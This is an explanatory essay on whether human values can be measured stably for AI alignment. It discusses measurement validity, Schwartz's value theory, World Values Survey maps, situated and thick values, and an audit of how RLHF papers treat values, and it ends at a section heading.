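# Can human values be measured stably for AI alignment, given that they depend on culture and context?

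## What would it mean to measure a value?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with what people consider important. In much of this work, researchers collect ratings of a model's answers, give models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans, or compute how close a model's answers come to those of a national population. They use the resulting numbers as proxies for human values, which nobody can observe directly. Critics from anthropology, design research, feminist epistemology and survey methodology doubt that the numbers measure one stable thing, because they think the meaning and weight of a value depend on culture and situation. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines "value", "measure" and "stable".

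A *value* is something a person or group considers important and uses to judge actions. A daughter who values honouring her parents may think well of a cousin who moved home to nurse his father, and badly of herself for forgetting to phone. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, with or without a reason. Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad, gets two answers, and gives the higher rating to the one that urges her to talk to her mother first. Respect for her parents might explain the rating, but so might the answer's length or tone, or the fact that she never wanted the job. A *norm* is a shared expectation about what people should do in a certain kind of situation, for example that grown children come home for New Year. She might follow this norm only to avoid a quarrel, or stay away even though she holds the value.

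Alignment researchers often borrow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which makes a similar distinction. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz holds that values "transcend specific actions and situations", whereas norms and attitudes usually concern particular ones. This definition assumes that values are constant across situations, which the critics dispute.

Alignment work uses value measures in three ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, so the ratings determine which behaviour is strengthened. After training, researchers test the model with questionnaires or benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). They also compare models with populations to find out whose values a model's answers resemble. These uses support different claims. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI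 Interaction* (2026) points out that a match with a population's opinions does not show how well a particular user feels the system fits their own values.

### From an idea to a score

Values are *constructs*, abstract qualities that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from indicators. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a position paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), describes four levels of measurement, from a construct to a number. It adapts a framework that Adcock and Collier published for political science in 2001.

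The top level is the *background concept*, the full range of meanings that people attach to an idea. For honouring one's parents, these include obeying them, supporting them with money, nursing them in old age, not contradicting them in public, giving them something to boast about and tending their graves. Some of these can conflict, as when a father asks his son to help hide a debt from the family and the son has to decide whether honour means obedience or something else.

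The *systematised concept* is the explicit definition that a researcher chooses from that spread. One could define the value as the importance an adult places on caring for living parents and consulting them before major decisions. The definition must also link the concept to something observable. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the answers, as when a settled respect for one's parents leads a person to agree with several statements about them. In a formative measure, the answers together define the construct. The researcher then picks indicators, say two about care and two about consultation, and states how they combine.

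*Operationalisation* turns this definition into the third level, the *instrument*, which is the procedure for producing scores. For people, it might consist of four statements, a response scale, a rule for averaging, and a decision about how to score respondents whose parents are dead. For a chatbot, it might consist of a hundred requests for advice about family conflicts and guidelines for the annotators who mark the replies. Applying the instrument to a sample gives the fourth level, the *score*, such as 4.5 for one respondent or 3.8 for a city.

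Keeping the levels separate helps identify what people disagree about when they dispute a score. Suppose someone objects that 3.8 is far too low for a city known for its filial devotion. They may think the definition should have included obedience, which is a dispute about the concept. Or they may think the translated statement about care sounded like a question about money, which is a dispute about the instrument. Better translation could fix the statement, but whether obedience belongs in the definition is a matter for moral argument.

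Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Their examples include two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, whose makers gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understandings, which could differ over whether a factually true generalisation counts. The same jump occurs in work on values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart et al., 2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. For the daughter and her chatbot, that means measuring filial respect by a single rating without first defining it.

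### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far an instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. *Validity* is how far the scores support the claim that people make from them. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from the simplest case, a person's height. Each reading *x* equals the true height *h* plus an error *e*:

*x* = *h* + *e*

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings converges on *h*, and the narrower the scatter, the more reliable the ruler. If the ruler's first two centimetres have broken off, every reading comes out as *h* + 2 + *e*, and taking more readings only brings the average closer to *h* + 2. Bias can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A man who adds the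 same four centimetres every time is consistent, but comparing men with women on such data still gives a wrong result.

The usual check on reliability is test-retest, which means measuring twice and comparing the results, on the assumption that what is being measured has not changed in between. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's cases, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Hardly anyone would believe that the teaching had changed that much. The assumption is harder to defend for values. If a man's rating of honouring his parents drops between March and September, he may have answered carelessly in September, or he may have fallen out with his father. It is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone. Psychologists therefore also look at internal consistency, which is how closely the answers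 to several questions about the same value go together. They often summarise it with a coefficient called alpha, which has a maximum of 1.

Validity has other aspects, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and has to be argued for. *Content validity* concerns coverage. A scale of honouring one's parents that asks only about money misses most of what people mean. *Convergent validity* requires that scores agree with those from other validated measures of the same thing. *Discriminant validity* requires that scores do not simply track something else. If they rise and fall exactly with religious attendance, or with a habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out, the scale is probably measuring that instead. *Predictive validity* requires that scores help to forecast something outside the questionnaire, such as who takes in an ailing parent. *Consequential validity*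 concerns what happens when people use the scores. If a company tuned an assistant to score high on filial respect, and the assistant then advised users with abusive parents to defer to them, Jacobs and Wallach would count that outcome in judging the measure.

Their clearest example of a measure that can be reliable without being valid comes from American health care. Hospitals use models to identify the patients with the greatest care needs and give them extra support. Many of these models measure need by future cost, which they predict from past cost. This measure can be reliable, since the same billing records yield the same prediction every time. But cost reflects access to care as well as health, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra support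 were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Retesting would not have revealed the problem, because it came from using cost to measure need.

An instrument is also valid only for a particular use. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers must re-examine its validity whenever they use it in a new context. Giving a language model a questionnaire that psychologists validated on people is a large change of context.

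### Two borrowed survey traditions

Alignment researchers who want a ready-made list of values often use Schwartz's. His theory defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives them from three requirements of human existence: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. He arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict, as seeking novelty does with keeping to custom. The circle is a continuum, and where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into 19 values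 and found support for the finer division in 15 samples from ten countries.

Honouring one's parents has no place of its own on Schwartz's circle of values. Respect for parents as people one deals with daily falls under conformity, which Schwartz describes as subordination to people such as parents, teachers or bosses. Respect for them because custom or religion demands it falls under tradition. Looking after them comes closest to benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of those near to oneself. This division is defensible, but someone who sees all three as parts of a single filial duty gets three separate scores and no measure of the combined duty they care about.

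The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the theory's values by asking respondents to read short portraits of people and say how similar each person is to themselves. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) quotes one portrait for conformity: "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Answers run from 0, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". The researcher averages the answers for each value and then usually subtracts the respondent's average over all the portraits, because some people find everyone a bit like themselves. A woman who averages 4.5 on conformity and 3.9 overall gets +0.6. A man with the same 4.5 but an overall average of 5.0 gets −0.5, so conformity is a comparatively low priority for him. A respondent's full set of these scores is their *value profile*.

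Schwartz reports an average alpha of .57 for the 21-item version of the instrument, which the European Social Survey uses. That is low by the usual standards, though it could hardly be high with about two items per value. The newest version, with 57 items, reaches .72 for the 19 narrower values. The 40-item version separated all ten values in only 44% of 97 samples. It separated at least eight in 88%, with two neighbouring values not distinguished from each other, which is roughly what one would expect if the values form a continuum around the circle.

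The other tradition, that of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, begins with countries. Their map uses answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to place societies on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The variable list *World Value Survey Data* gives five indicators for each axis. The first axis uses the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of what children should learn at home. The second uses happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and an index of priorities for the country.

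For the children's index, for example, respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn, and the researcher codes each quality 1 if chosen and 2 if not. The index is the sum of the codes for religious faith and obedience minus the sum for independence and determination. Someone who picks faith and obedience but neither of the others gets (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, the traditional extreme, and someone who makes the opposite choice gets +2. Inglehart and Welzel then average each indicator by country and run a factor analysis on the averages to find a few dimensions that account for most of the correlations among the indicators. A country's two factor scores are its coordinates on the map.

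A country's position on the map is only a rough guide to how far its people respect their parents. None of the ten indicators is about a respondent's own parents; the closest is the obedience option for children. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, list the importance of parent-child ties among the marks of traditional societies, while the World Values Survey's announcement of the 2023 *WVS Cultural Map* links family obligation to the other axis, describing self-expression as autonomy from kinship obligations in planning one's life. According to *World Value Survey Data*, the belief that one must always love and respect one's parents, however they behave, correlates with both axes across 65 societies, at .50 with the traditional pole and .64 with the survival pole. A country's position is an even weaker guide to any one citizen's view, because a correlation between country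 averages need not hold between individuals.

Haller (2002), in *Theory and Method*, objects that the scales are heterogeneous collections of items. It is hard to name a single attitude that makes a person happy, trusting and ready to sign petitions. This is a strong objection to reading a score as a trait of a person. It is a weaker objection if the axes only summarise how countries differ, which is the more modest reading and the one the construction supports.

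### Four senses of "stable"

Stability *across time* is the kind that survey researchers document best. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report that countries' scores in successive survey waves correlate at .95 on the survival/self-expression axis and .92 on the traditional/secular one, comparable to the stability of national income per head. But a correlation is unaffected by any shift that all countries share, and would be 1 if every country moved the same distance in the same direction. Inglehart and Welzel note that the publics of nearly all rich countries have moved towards self-expression. A developer who had matched a model to a country's average in 1990 would therefore now have an outdated model, even though the countries' relative positions have changed little.

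A population's average values can also stay stable while individuals' values change. Inglehart (1985), in *Aggregate Stability and Individual-Level Flux in Mass Belief Systems*, found that individuals' value priorities were only modestly stable, while the aggregate was remarkably stable. For example, if a hundred people come to care more about order and another hundred come to care less by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

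Repeating a questionnaire does not test whether a value is stable *across situations*. Schwartz's instruments deliberately name no context. He allows that people's priorities in particular settings may vary around their general ones, and suggests changing the instructions to study work or family. For example, a woman might rate herself as very similar to a portrait of a dutiful person every spring for ten years. She might consult her parents about her marriage but never think of consulting them about her job. Her score would be stable over time but would not reflect that difference.

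Even so, answers to questions about values sometimes reflect the situation at the time. In the index of priorities for the country, people choose between maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving citizens more say and protecting free speech. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, tracked the index in six West European countries from 1970 to 2000. The gap between older and younger generations lasted throughout, but every generation's scores shifted with inflation. This is not very surprising, since "fighting rising prices" is one of the four options, and it leaves open whether people's values changed or only their view of current conditions.

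Stability across cultures can mean that a value has the same importance or that it has the same meaning. Schwartz reports evidence for the same circular arrangement of compatible and conflicting values in samples from 67 nations, although the weight people give to each value varies widely. Comparing scores across cultures also requires measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the value they measure in the same way in every group.

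Stability *across instruments* means that different procedures lead to the same conclusion. Inglehart and Welzel compared two survey programmes in 22 societies and found that the share of people who never or practically never attend religious services correlated at .97, with an average gap of 3.5 percentage points. That is impressive, but both programmes asked the same question, and it was about a habit. Comparing the PVQ with Schwartz's older and more abstract value survey is a harder test. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) found convergent and discriminant validity between the two among 200 Israeli students, but did not test whether the instruments also agree across cultures. The PVQ and the Inglehart-Welzel map can't be compared on honouring one's parents, because the PVQ splits that value among three scores and the map has no question about it.

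## In what ways do values depend on culture and context?

Schwartz's questionnaires don't specify a context because his theory treats values as goals that people hold across contexts. Critics of value measurement reject this view, but when they call values "contextual" or "situated", they may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that the *weight* of a value varies. A man may put his parents' wishes ahead of his own when he chooses a wife but ignore them when he chooses a phone, and people in one country may on average give parents' wishes more weight than people in another. A stronger claim is that the *meaning* of a value varies, and so do the acts that fulfil it. Two women may both think it very important to honour their parents, but one thinks this requires obeying them and the other thinks it requires sometimes arguing with them honestly.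 The strongest claim is that a value has *no definite content* before a situation arises. On this view, there is no fact about what honouring her father requires of a woman, even by her own standards, until he falls ill and she has to decide what to do.

Dependence on culture is separate from dependence on situation. Filial duty might mean one thing in Seoul and another in Stockholm, yet mean the same to any one Swede at home, at work and in hospital. Writing a questionnaire only for Swedes would avoid the problem of cultural differences, but it wouldn't help if a Swede's idea of duty changed between the office and the hospital.

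### Situated values

*Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) makes all three claims at different points. It is a perspective paper that argues from examples and earlier literature. It draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how ideas about gender, and the experiences that go with it, affect how people produce knowledge. One of the field's central ideas is that what people know depends on their situation. The paper extends this idea to what people value.

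They define a situation as the combination of a user, an AI system and a context at a particular moment. The user brings experiences and a mood, the system has a tone and an interface, and the context includes culture, friends and surroundings. There are almost infinitely many such factors. A *situated value* is one whose interpretation, rank among other values and how it is realised all depend on the situation.

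Arzberger and colleagues use fairness as their main example of how interpretations of a value vary. On a view that goes back to John Rawls, a fair distribution makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. On an Aristotelian principle, fairness means treating like cases alike. Michael Walzer held that each kind of good, such as work or health, has its own principles of just distribution. A system that follows one of these conceptions will sometimes violate the others. Arzberger and colleagues also give the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems", which one group might regard as hate speech and another as a valid expression of frustration.

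The fairness example is the stronger of the two. People who disagree about the sentence on immigrants may well share a value, such as opposition to contempt for a whole group, and disagree only about whether the sentence expresses it. Rawls and Aristotle, by contrast, disagree about what fairness is. But a researcher could state each conception of fairness in a sentence and ask people which one they hold and where they would apply it.

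The means of realising a value also vary with context. According to Arzberger and colleagues, maximising the welfare of the worst-off calls for fewer false positives in lending (loans to people who can't repay them and sink into debt) but fewer false negatives in health care (illnesses that doctors miss and leave untreated). The example assumes the value itself stays the same, so it counts only against measures that count acts, such as one that judged every system's fairness by its rate of false positives. Their hate speech example works similarly. One speaker uses a racial slur, another remarks mildly that certain people don't belong in the community, and a list of forbidden words catches only the slur.

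*Hierarchy* here means the relative weight given to different values. Organisations and individuals differ, for instance, in how much hateful speech they will tolerate for the sake of free expression.

All this is compatible with each value having a definite content in each setting. Arzberger and colleagues go further when they write that interpretations, means and hierarchies are "not predetermined or fixed but rather unfold dynamically" in response to situations, and that nobody can define the exact meaning of a value apart from the circumstances in which people apply it. But they also deny that every situation needs separate treatment, since situations have much in common and groups defined by factors such as culture and location often share values. They even allow their account to rest on a general moral theory, such as act utilitarianism, which tells people to create the greatest happiness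 for the greatest number. If so, at least one standard holds in every situation. Values may also be measurable without exact definitions. Researchers measure intelligence and poverty, whose meaning they can state only approximately, but they have to show each time that the approximation is good enough for the purpose.

### Lists, lived experience and hypotheses

Design researchers argued about this well before chatbots. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design to take human values into account throughout the design of technology. Their approach came with a list of values that often matter, such as privacy, trust and autonomy. In *Values as Lived Experience*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) objected that such a list steers designers towards the values already on it. They used three case studies to argue for starting with how people themselves express what matters to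 them. For example, a designer who asks care home residents about privacy may never learn that they care more about who sits next to whom at dinner.

This is a good objection to fixed lists, and it applies equally to Schwartz's ten values and Friedman's list. In measurement terms, it concerns content validity. It doesn't suggest that values lack content before a situation arises, since Le Dantec and colleagues wanted to help designers discover values, which assumes that the values already exist.

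*Values as hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) rejects the idea that designers should discover values and then apply them, which it calls the identify/apply logic. According to *Ethics and Values in Design* (Donia and Shaw, 2021), this logic assumes that many problems with technology come from too little engagement with values, so designers need better ways to find and apply the right ones. Researchers who share this assumption mostly debate whether to find values through discussion or through empirical research where people use the technology. JafariNaimi's summary on the University of Washington's *Values as Hypotheses* page rejects the logic because the same value may be both valuable and not valuable in what it contributes to a design. For example, privacy that protects a patient from a nosy employer can also protect a carer who hits him. JafariNaimi and colleagues would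 instead begin by asking what situation calls for action, and what action it calls for.

They take this from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that Dewey distinguished valuing a thing, which can be as unreflective as enjoying an ice cream, from judging whether one ought to value it. Such a judgement includes a prediction that acting in a certain way would have certain consequences and that one would value them. Suppose a woman who loves ice cream finds that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She predicts that the lactose-free kind will make her happiest, and tries it. If it tastes of chalk, her judgement was wrong and she revises it. Dewey thought people should treat moral judgements as provisional in the same way.

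In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) find three notions of value in Dewey's writings: an immediate reaction, the result of a judgement, and a general idea that people form from earlier judgements and bring to new ones. Dewey thought general ideas of value exist because similar situations recur. Van de Poel and Kudina base their own definition of value on the third notion. They hold that values carry over from earlier experience and that people in a society share them to some extent.

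Dewey's view therefore fits poorly with the claim that values have no prior content. A hypothesis has to predict something before the test, or the test could never count against it. If honouring her father required nothing definite of a woman before he fell ill, moving home to nurse him could not teach her that she had been mistaken about it. Dewey did believe that judgement sometimes creates new values. But he thought this happens in inquiries that begin when a situation is unsettled, and that existing values partly guide even those.

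Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, apply the same philosophy to finding out what people value. They warn of an "entity trap": because "privacy" and "honesty" are nouns, researchers tend to think of them as ready-made things that people can report on request. Boenink and Kudina see values as products of valuing, much of which is habit. Someone who drives to work every day doesn't decide each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability, and the habit may have begun because there was no bus. Boenink and Kudina therefore have little confidence in surveys of value preferences, which produce abstract summaries and make a word like "autonomy" appear to have one meaning when respondents may have several in mind.

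Boenink and Kudina's best example is a doctor who is committed to respecting patients' autonomy but still has to work out what that requires for Mr Smith, who has now come three weeks in a row with a minor complaint. They add that valuing is not wholly situational, because past experience gives people a default to start from. They also offer their approach as a complement to other methods and don't rule any out. A survey could in principle measure a doctor's default, but it would miss what the doctor decides to do about Mr Smith, which may be what a developer of medical software most needs to know.

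### Thick concepts and thick descriptions

A distinction from moral philosophy helps explain why words for values can be hard to translate. Bernard Williams introduced the term *thick concept* in 1985 for concepts that combine evaluation with description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* recounts. "Selfish" is one example, since calling an act selfish condemns it and also says that the agent gave herself a certain priority over others. Concepts like "wrong" and "good" are called thin, because calling an act wrong, for instance, says almost nothing about what kind of act it was. Williams described thick concepts as both action-guiding and guided by the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* takes this to mean that they typically indicate reasons for action, and that whether they apply correctly depends on how the world is.

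Many thick concepts belong to a particular way of life. "Chaste" has a role in a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble" in a culture of honour. Societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it, and some may have no such concept. If a researcher asks people in two societies with distinct concepts to rate how important courage is to them, their average ratings may be about different qualities.

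One remedy is to replace the word with a neutral description, such as staying at one's post in spite of danger. Whether this works depends on whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. They often seem separable, but philosophers disagree. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and so must condemn it. The usual reply is that, by the same reasoning, anyone who recognises an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd, yet many people don't. If the reply is right, a researcher can describe the behaviour in one question and ask for an evaluation in another. Other philosophers think the parts are inseparable. *Thick Concepts and Thick Descriptions* (Kirchin, 2013) argues that philosophers work with too narrow an idea of evaluation, and that a broader one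 makes separation less credible. If the parts are inseparable, an outsider relying on the neutral description will misclassify some cases, for example by counting as courageous a sentry who stayed at his post because he had fallen asleep.

Either way, thick concepts don't support the claim that values are empty until a situation arises, because they come with conditions for their use and settle more in advance than thin concepts do. Their cultural specificity supports the claim that values vary in meaning.

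*Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* (2025), an essay on an online forum, applies Williams's distinction to AI alignment and criticises developers for relying on thin notions such as honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. The classification is doubtful, at least for honesty, which philosophers commonly discuss as a thick concept. A better complaint is that developers measure honesty thinly, by checking whether a model avoids factual falsehoods, and leave out much of what people mean by an honest friend or an honest account. The essay still defends turning thick concepts into metrics as necessary for building and evaluating AI systems, so long as people treat the metrics as scaffolding and keep them open to challenge.

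A *thick description* is an account of behaviour that includes what people mean by what they do. Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from this term, but a thick description, unlike a thick concept, need not evaluate anything. For example, "She bowed low to her father-in-law so that the guests would see it" is a thick description, while "She was dutiful" applies a thick concept.

The phrase "thick description" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous in a 1973 collection of essays. In *Thick Description*, Geertz retells Ryle's example of two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch, while the other is winking at a friend, but the two movements would look identical on camera. For Geertz, culture consists of the "webs of significance" that people have spun, and the study of it is interpretive,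 "in search of meaning". Similarly, when a rater clicks on one of two chatbot answers, the click looks the same in the log whether it came from respect for parents or from a dislike of long answers.

How much this matters for measurement depends on whether one accepts Ryle's or Geertz's version of thick description. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, points out that Ryle's thick description is a thin one with adverbial information added. On Ryle's version, an alignment researcher could improve the log by recording why each rater clicked and what they had in mind. For Geertz, as Descombes reads him, the anthropologist never has access to a thin description and works from the start with the participants' own conflicting interpretations. The rater's stated reason is then one more thing to interpret, which makes measurement harder but doesn't rule it out. Two anthropologists can compare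 their readings of the same wink, and if trained readers usually agree, a researcher can use their judgements as data.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it may be no reason at all if she stole the book from a library.

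The troublesome cases for value measurement are those in which a reason that usually counts for an action counts against it. Suppose a questionnaire shows that a man cares a great deal about pleasing his father. Usually, he will count it in favour of an action that it would please his father. But if the father would enjoy seeing his other son humiliated, the man may think that this pleasure makes the humiliation worse. His score would then favour the wrong choice, and so would a somewhat lower score.

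Holism is about reasons for acts, though, and a person's values could stay the same while those reasons change. The man may care about his father and his brother just as he did before. Holism is also compatible with general rules, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006). For example, "Pleasing someone is a reason for an act unless the pleasure is in another's suffering" is a general rule under which pleasure counts in some cases and not in others. If a value has only a few such conditions, a researcher can write them into the questions. Dancy thinks that moral judgement does not depend on having suitable rules, and if the conditions are endless, no questionnaire could include them all. Whether a given value has a few conditions or endless ones is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one value to another.

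### Why Schwartz expects values to persist

Schwartz's theory allows for much of this variation. It treats values as abstract goals, so it predicts that people will pursue the same goal through different acts. *Basic Human Values* adds that a value influences action when it is relevant in the context and important to the person, and that most choices involve a trade-off between competing values. The man who consults his parents about his marriage but ignores them when he buys a phone may hold the same values in both decisions and think that respect for his parents is relevant only to the first.

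He argues that values share a structure across cultures because people everywhere have the same needs. Those needs plausibly make some goals conflict in any society. His samples from 67 nations show a similar circle of values, which would be unlikely if respondents in different countries attached unrelated meanings to the same portraits. But the circle could still appear despite many smaller differences in meaning, because it depends only on which values tend to go together.

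Schwartz has weaker grounds for claiming that values persist across situations than for claiming that they have a shared structure. He includes persistence in his definition of a value, and his standard questionnaires can't test it.

### From dependence to "no stable measure"

Critics often move quickly from the premise that values depend on context to the conclusion that nobody can measure them stably. Written out in full, the argument needs something like these steps:

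1. The weight and meaning of values depend on culture and situation.
2. What depends on culture and situation has no amount or content that holds across them.
3. A measure is stable only if the thing it measures stays the same wherever people use the scores.
4. Alignment researchers use value scores across many cultures and situations.
5. So alignment researchers have no stable measure of values.

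Schwartz would accept step 1 as a claim about how much weight people give each value. Step 4 is hard to deny for a chatbot that people use worldwide. Step 3 is too strict, because a hospital that wants to know how its own patients weigh privacy against speed needs scores that hold in that hospital, not everywhere. The main problem is step 2, which is true for some kinds of dependence and false for others.

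If only the weight of a value varies, step 2 is false. Blood pressure rises on the stairs and falls during sleep, but doctors can still measure it by taking it at rest or recording it for a whole day. The weight of a value can likewise be measured even if it varies with the situation. Suppose Anna gives her parents' wishes a weight of 5 out of 6 in family matters and 1 at work, while Ben gives his parents' wishes 4 and 2. A questionnaire that names no context might give both of them their average, 3, and miss the difference between them. Measuring each person's weight in each context would capture the difference in four numbers. If everyone's weight dropped by the same amount at work, a single general score for each person would be enough to rank people correctly in both settings.

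Alignment researchers often make the mistake of leaving the rater's situation out of the data. In a hypothetical case from Arzberger and colleagues, a rater under acute stress asks a model how to deal with stress and prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one. The developers never learn about the stress, and the training process treats the choice as a preference for sympathy in all situations. The model then offers comfort to people who need advice. This is a serious failure, but the developers could have asked about the rater's situation, and nothing in the case suggests that the rater's values were indefinite.

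Differences in what a value means to people are a bigger problem, because they undermine comparison. Suppose two cities both average 3.8 on honouring one's parents, but people in one are thinking of obedience and people in the other of nursing. The equal scores don't show that the cities agree, and if one average rose to 4.5, that wouldn't show that its people valued the same thing more. The scores might still be good measures within each city. Survey researchers check for this problem by testing for measurement invariance. They can also avoid some of it by asking a narrower question, such as whether grown children should take a sick parent into their home. The answers are easier to compare, though they cover less of what people mean by honour.

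Step 2 would hold without qualification only if values had no definite content before a situation arises. In terms of the equation for a person's height, *x* = *h* + *e*, there would then be readings and errors but nothing corresponding to the true height *h*, so better translation or more questions couldn't make the measurements more accurate.

A claim that strong needs more evidence than disagreement or inconsistency. If it were true, we would expect a person's general answers about a value to predict their judgement in a new situation no better than a stranger's answers do. We would also expect different ways of asking to produce unrelated answers, even from people who had thought carefully. Some psychological evidence points in this direction. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance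 of a large one. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists have since argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked influences the result.

Someone who thinks values can be measured can still accept this finding. The reversals followed a pattern that other experimenters could reproduce, so people were not answering at random. The reversals also concerned unfamiliar gambles, and someone who has no settled price for a gamble may still have a settled view about whether to abandon a sick parent. Regret also counts against the strongest claim, that values take shape only in the act of choosing. If that were true, it would make little sense for people to say that they acted against their values.

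The claim is most plausible for situations nobody has faced before. Suppose a company offers a woman a chatbot that imitates her dead father, and she wonders whether using it would honour or insult him. Her past answers about filial duty may not settle the question, and she may not know what she thinks until she has tried it or refused. If researchers survey her beforehand, she may make up an answer on the spot.

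## How does alignment research measure values now?

Most alignment researchers measure values by collecting preferences. They show a person, or increasingly another language model, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The main evidence about this practice comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which audits 94 papers. Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback, including OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of the four, and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two co-authors then read each remaining paper and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it treats values as static or dynamic. Each question had two possible answers plus "not applicable".

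| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators | Minimum share on which both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 84% |
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 81% |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 75% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 67% |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% | 42% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 29% |

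The last column shows the smallest share of papers on which both annotators could have given the answer in question. It is calculated from the other two columns as the reported share minus half the disagreement rate, because when two annotators disagree about a paper, at most one of them gave that answer. This assumes that the reported shares pool both annotators' answers.

The top four findings pass this test, but the bottom two don't. Even if every disputed paper were counted as defining values, about two thirds of the papers would still lack a definition. The annotators agreed on "static or dynamic" about half the time, as they would by guessing at random, so the audit doesn't show that most of the field treats values as static. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but agreement on the fifteen questions they list averages about 70%.

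The audit is good evidence that most of these papers lack a definition, but poor evidence of which ones. Annotators agreed on only 75% of papers, and two annotators who each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers would agree on 67%.

Some of the questions also made particular answers likely. A paper counted as treating values as static if it didn't explain how values change, so a paper on faster training that never mentioned the subject could count. "Measurable" meant that researchers can record values as data with negligible loss of precision, but a developer who collects ratings may consider them much less precise. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, so it isn't surprising that the papers citing them rely on preferences. The 82% therefore describes this line of research better than it describes alignment research in general.

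Smart and colleagues answer that they never claimed their survey was objective, and that their annotators are not interchangeable. That is reasonable, but developers who average out disagreement between raters could not give the same answer.

### What the raters are asked

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Empty Signifier Problem* why alignment research leaves so much undefined. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" for a term without a fixed meaning that people can rally around because each group gives it its own. Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" works like this. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but people disagree about what that means once someone has to write instructions for raters.

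The people who write instructions for raters have to decide what to ask about and who interprets the terms. They can ask a broad question ("Which answer is better?") or ask about specific traits, such as honesty. The instructions can be prescriptive, with detailed definitions for every rater to follow, or descriptive, leaving raters to apply their own understanding. Google wrote specific and fairly prescriptive instructions for its chatbot LaMDA, and based their definition of safety on its own AI principles. Anthropic named the traits "helpful" and "harmless" but mostly let its crowdworkers interpret them "as they see fit".

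Kirk and colleagues don't recommend one approach over the other, but the choice determines how to interpret disagreement among raters. A rater who departs from the others has probably made a mistake if the instructions were prescriptive, but if they were descriptive, she may have a different idea of harm, which the researcher may want to learn about. Developers sometimes combine the two views. Kirk and colleagues quote an OpenAI paper that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discusses disagreement as noise that might be averaged out. They also point out that Anthropic's widely used dataset relied on raters' own interpretations but made no provision for recording who the raters were. In the audit, only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually fewer than 100.

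### From ratings to a reward

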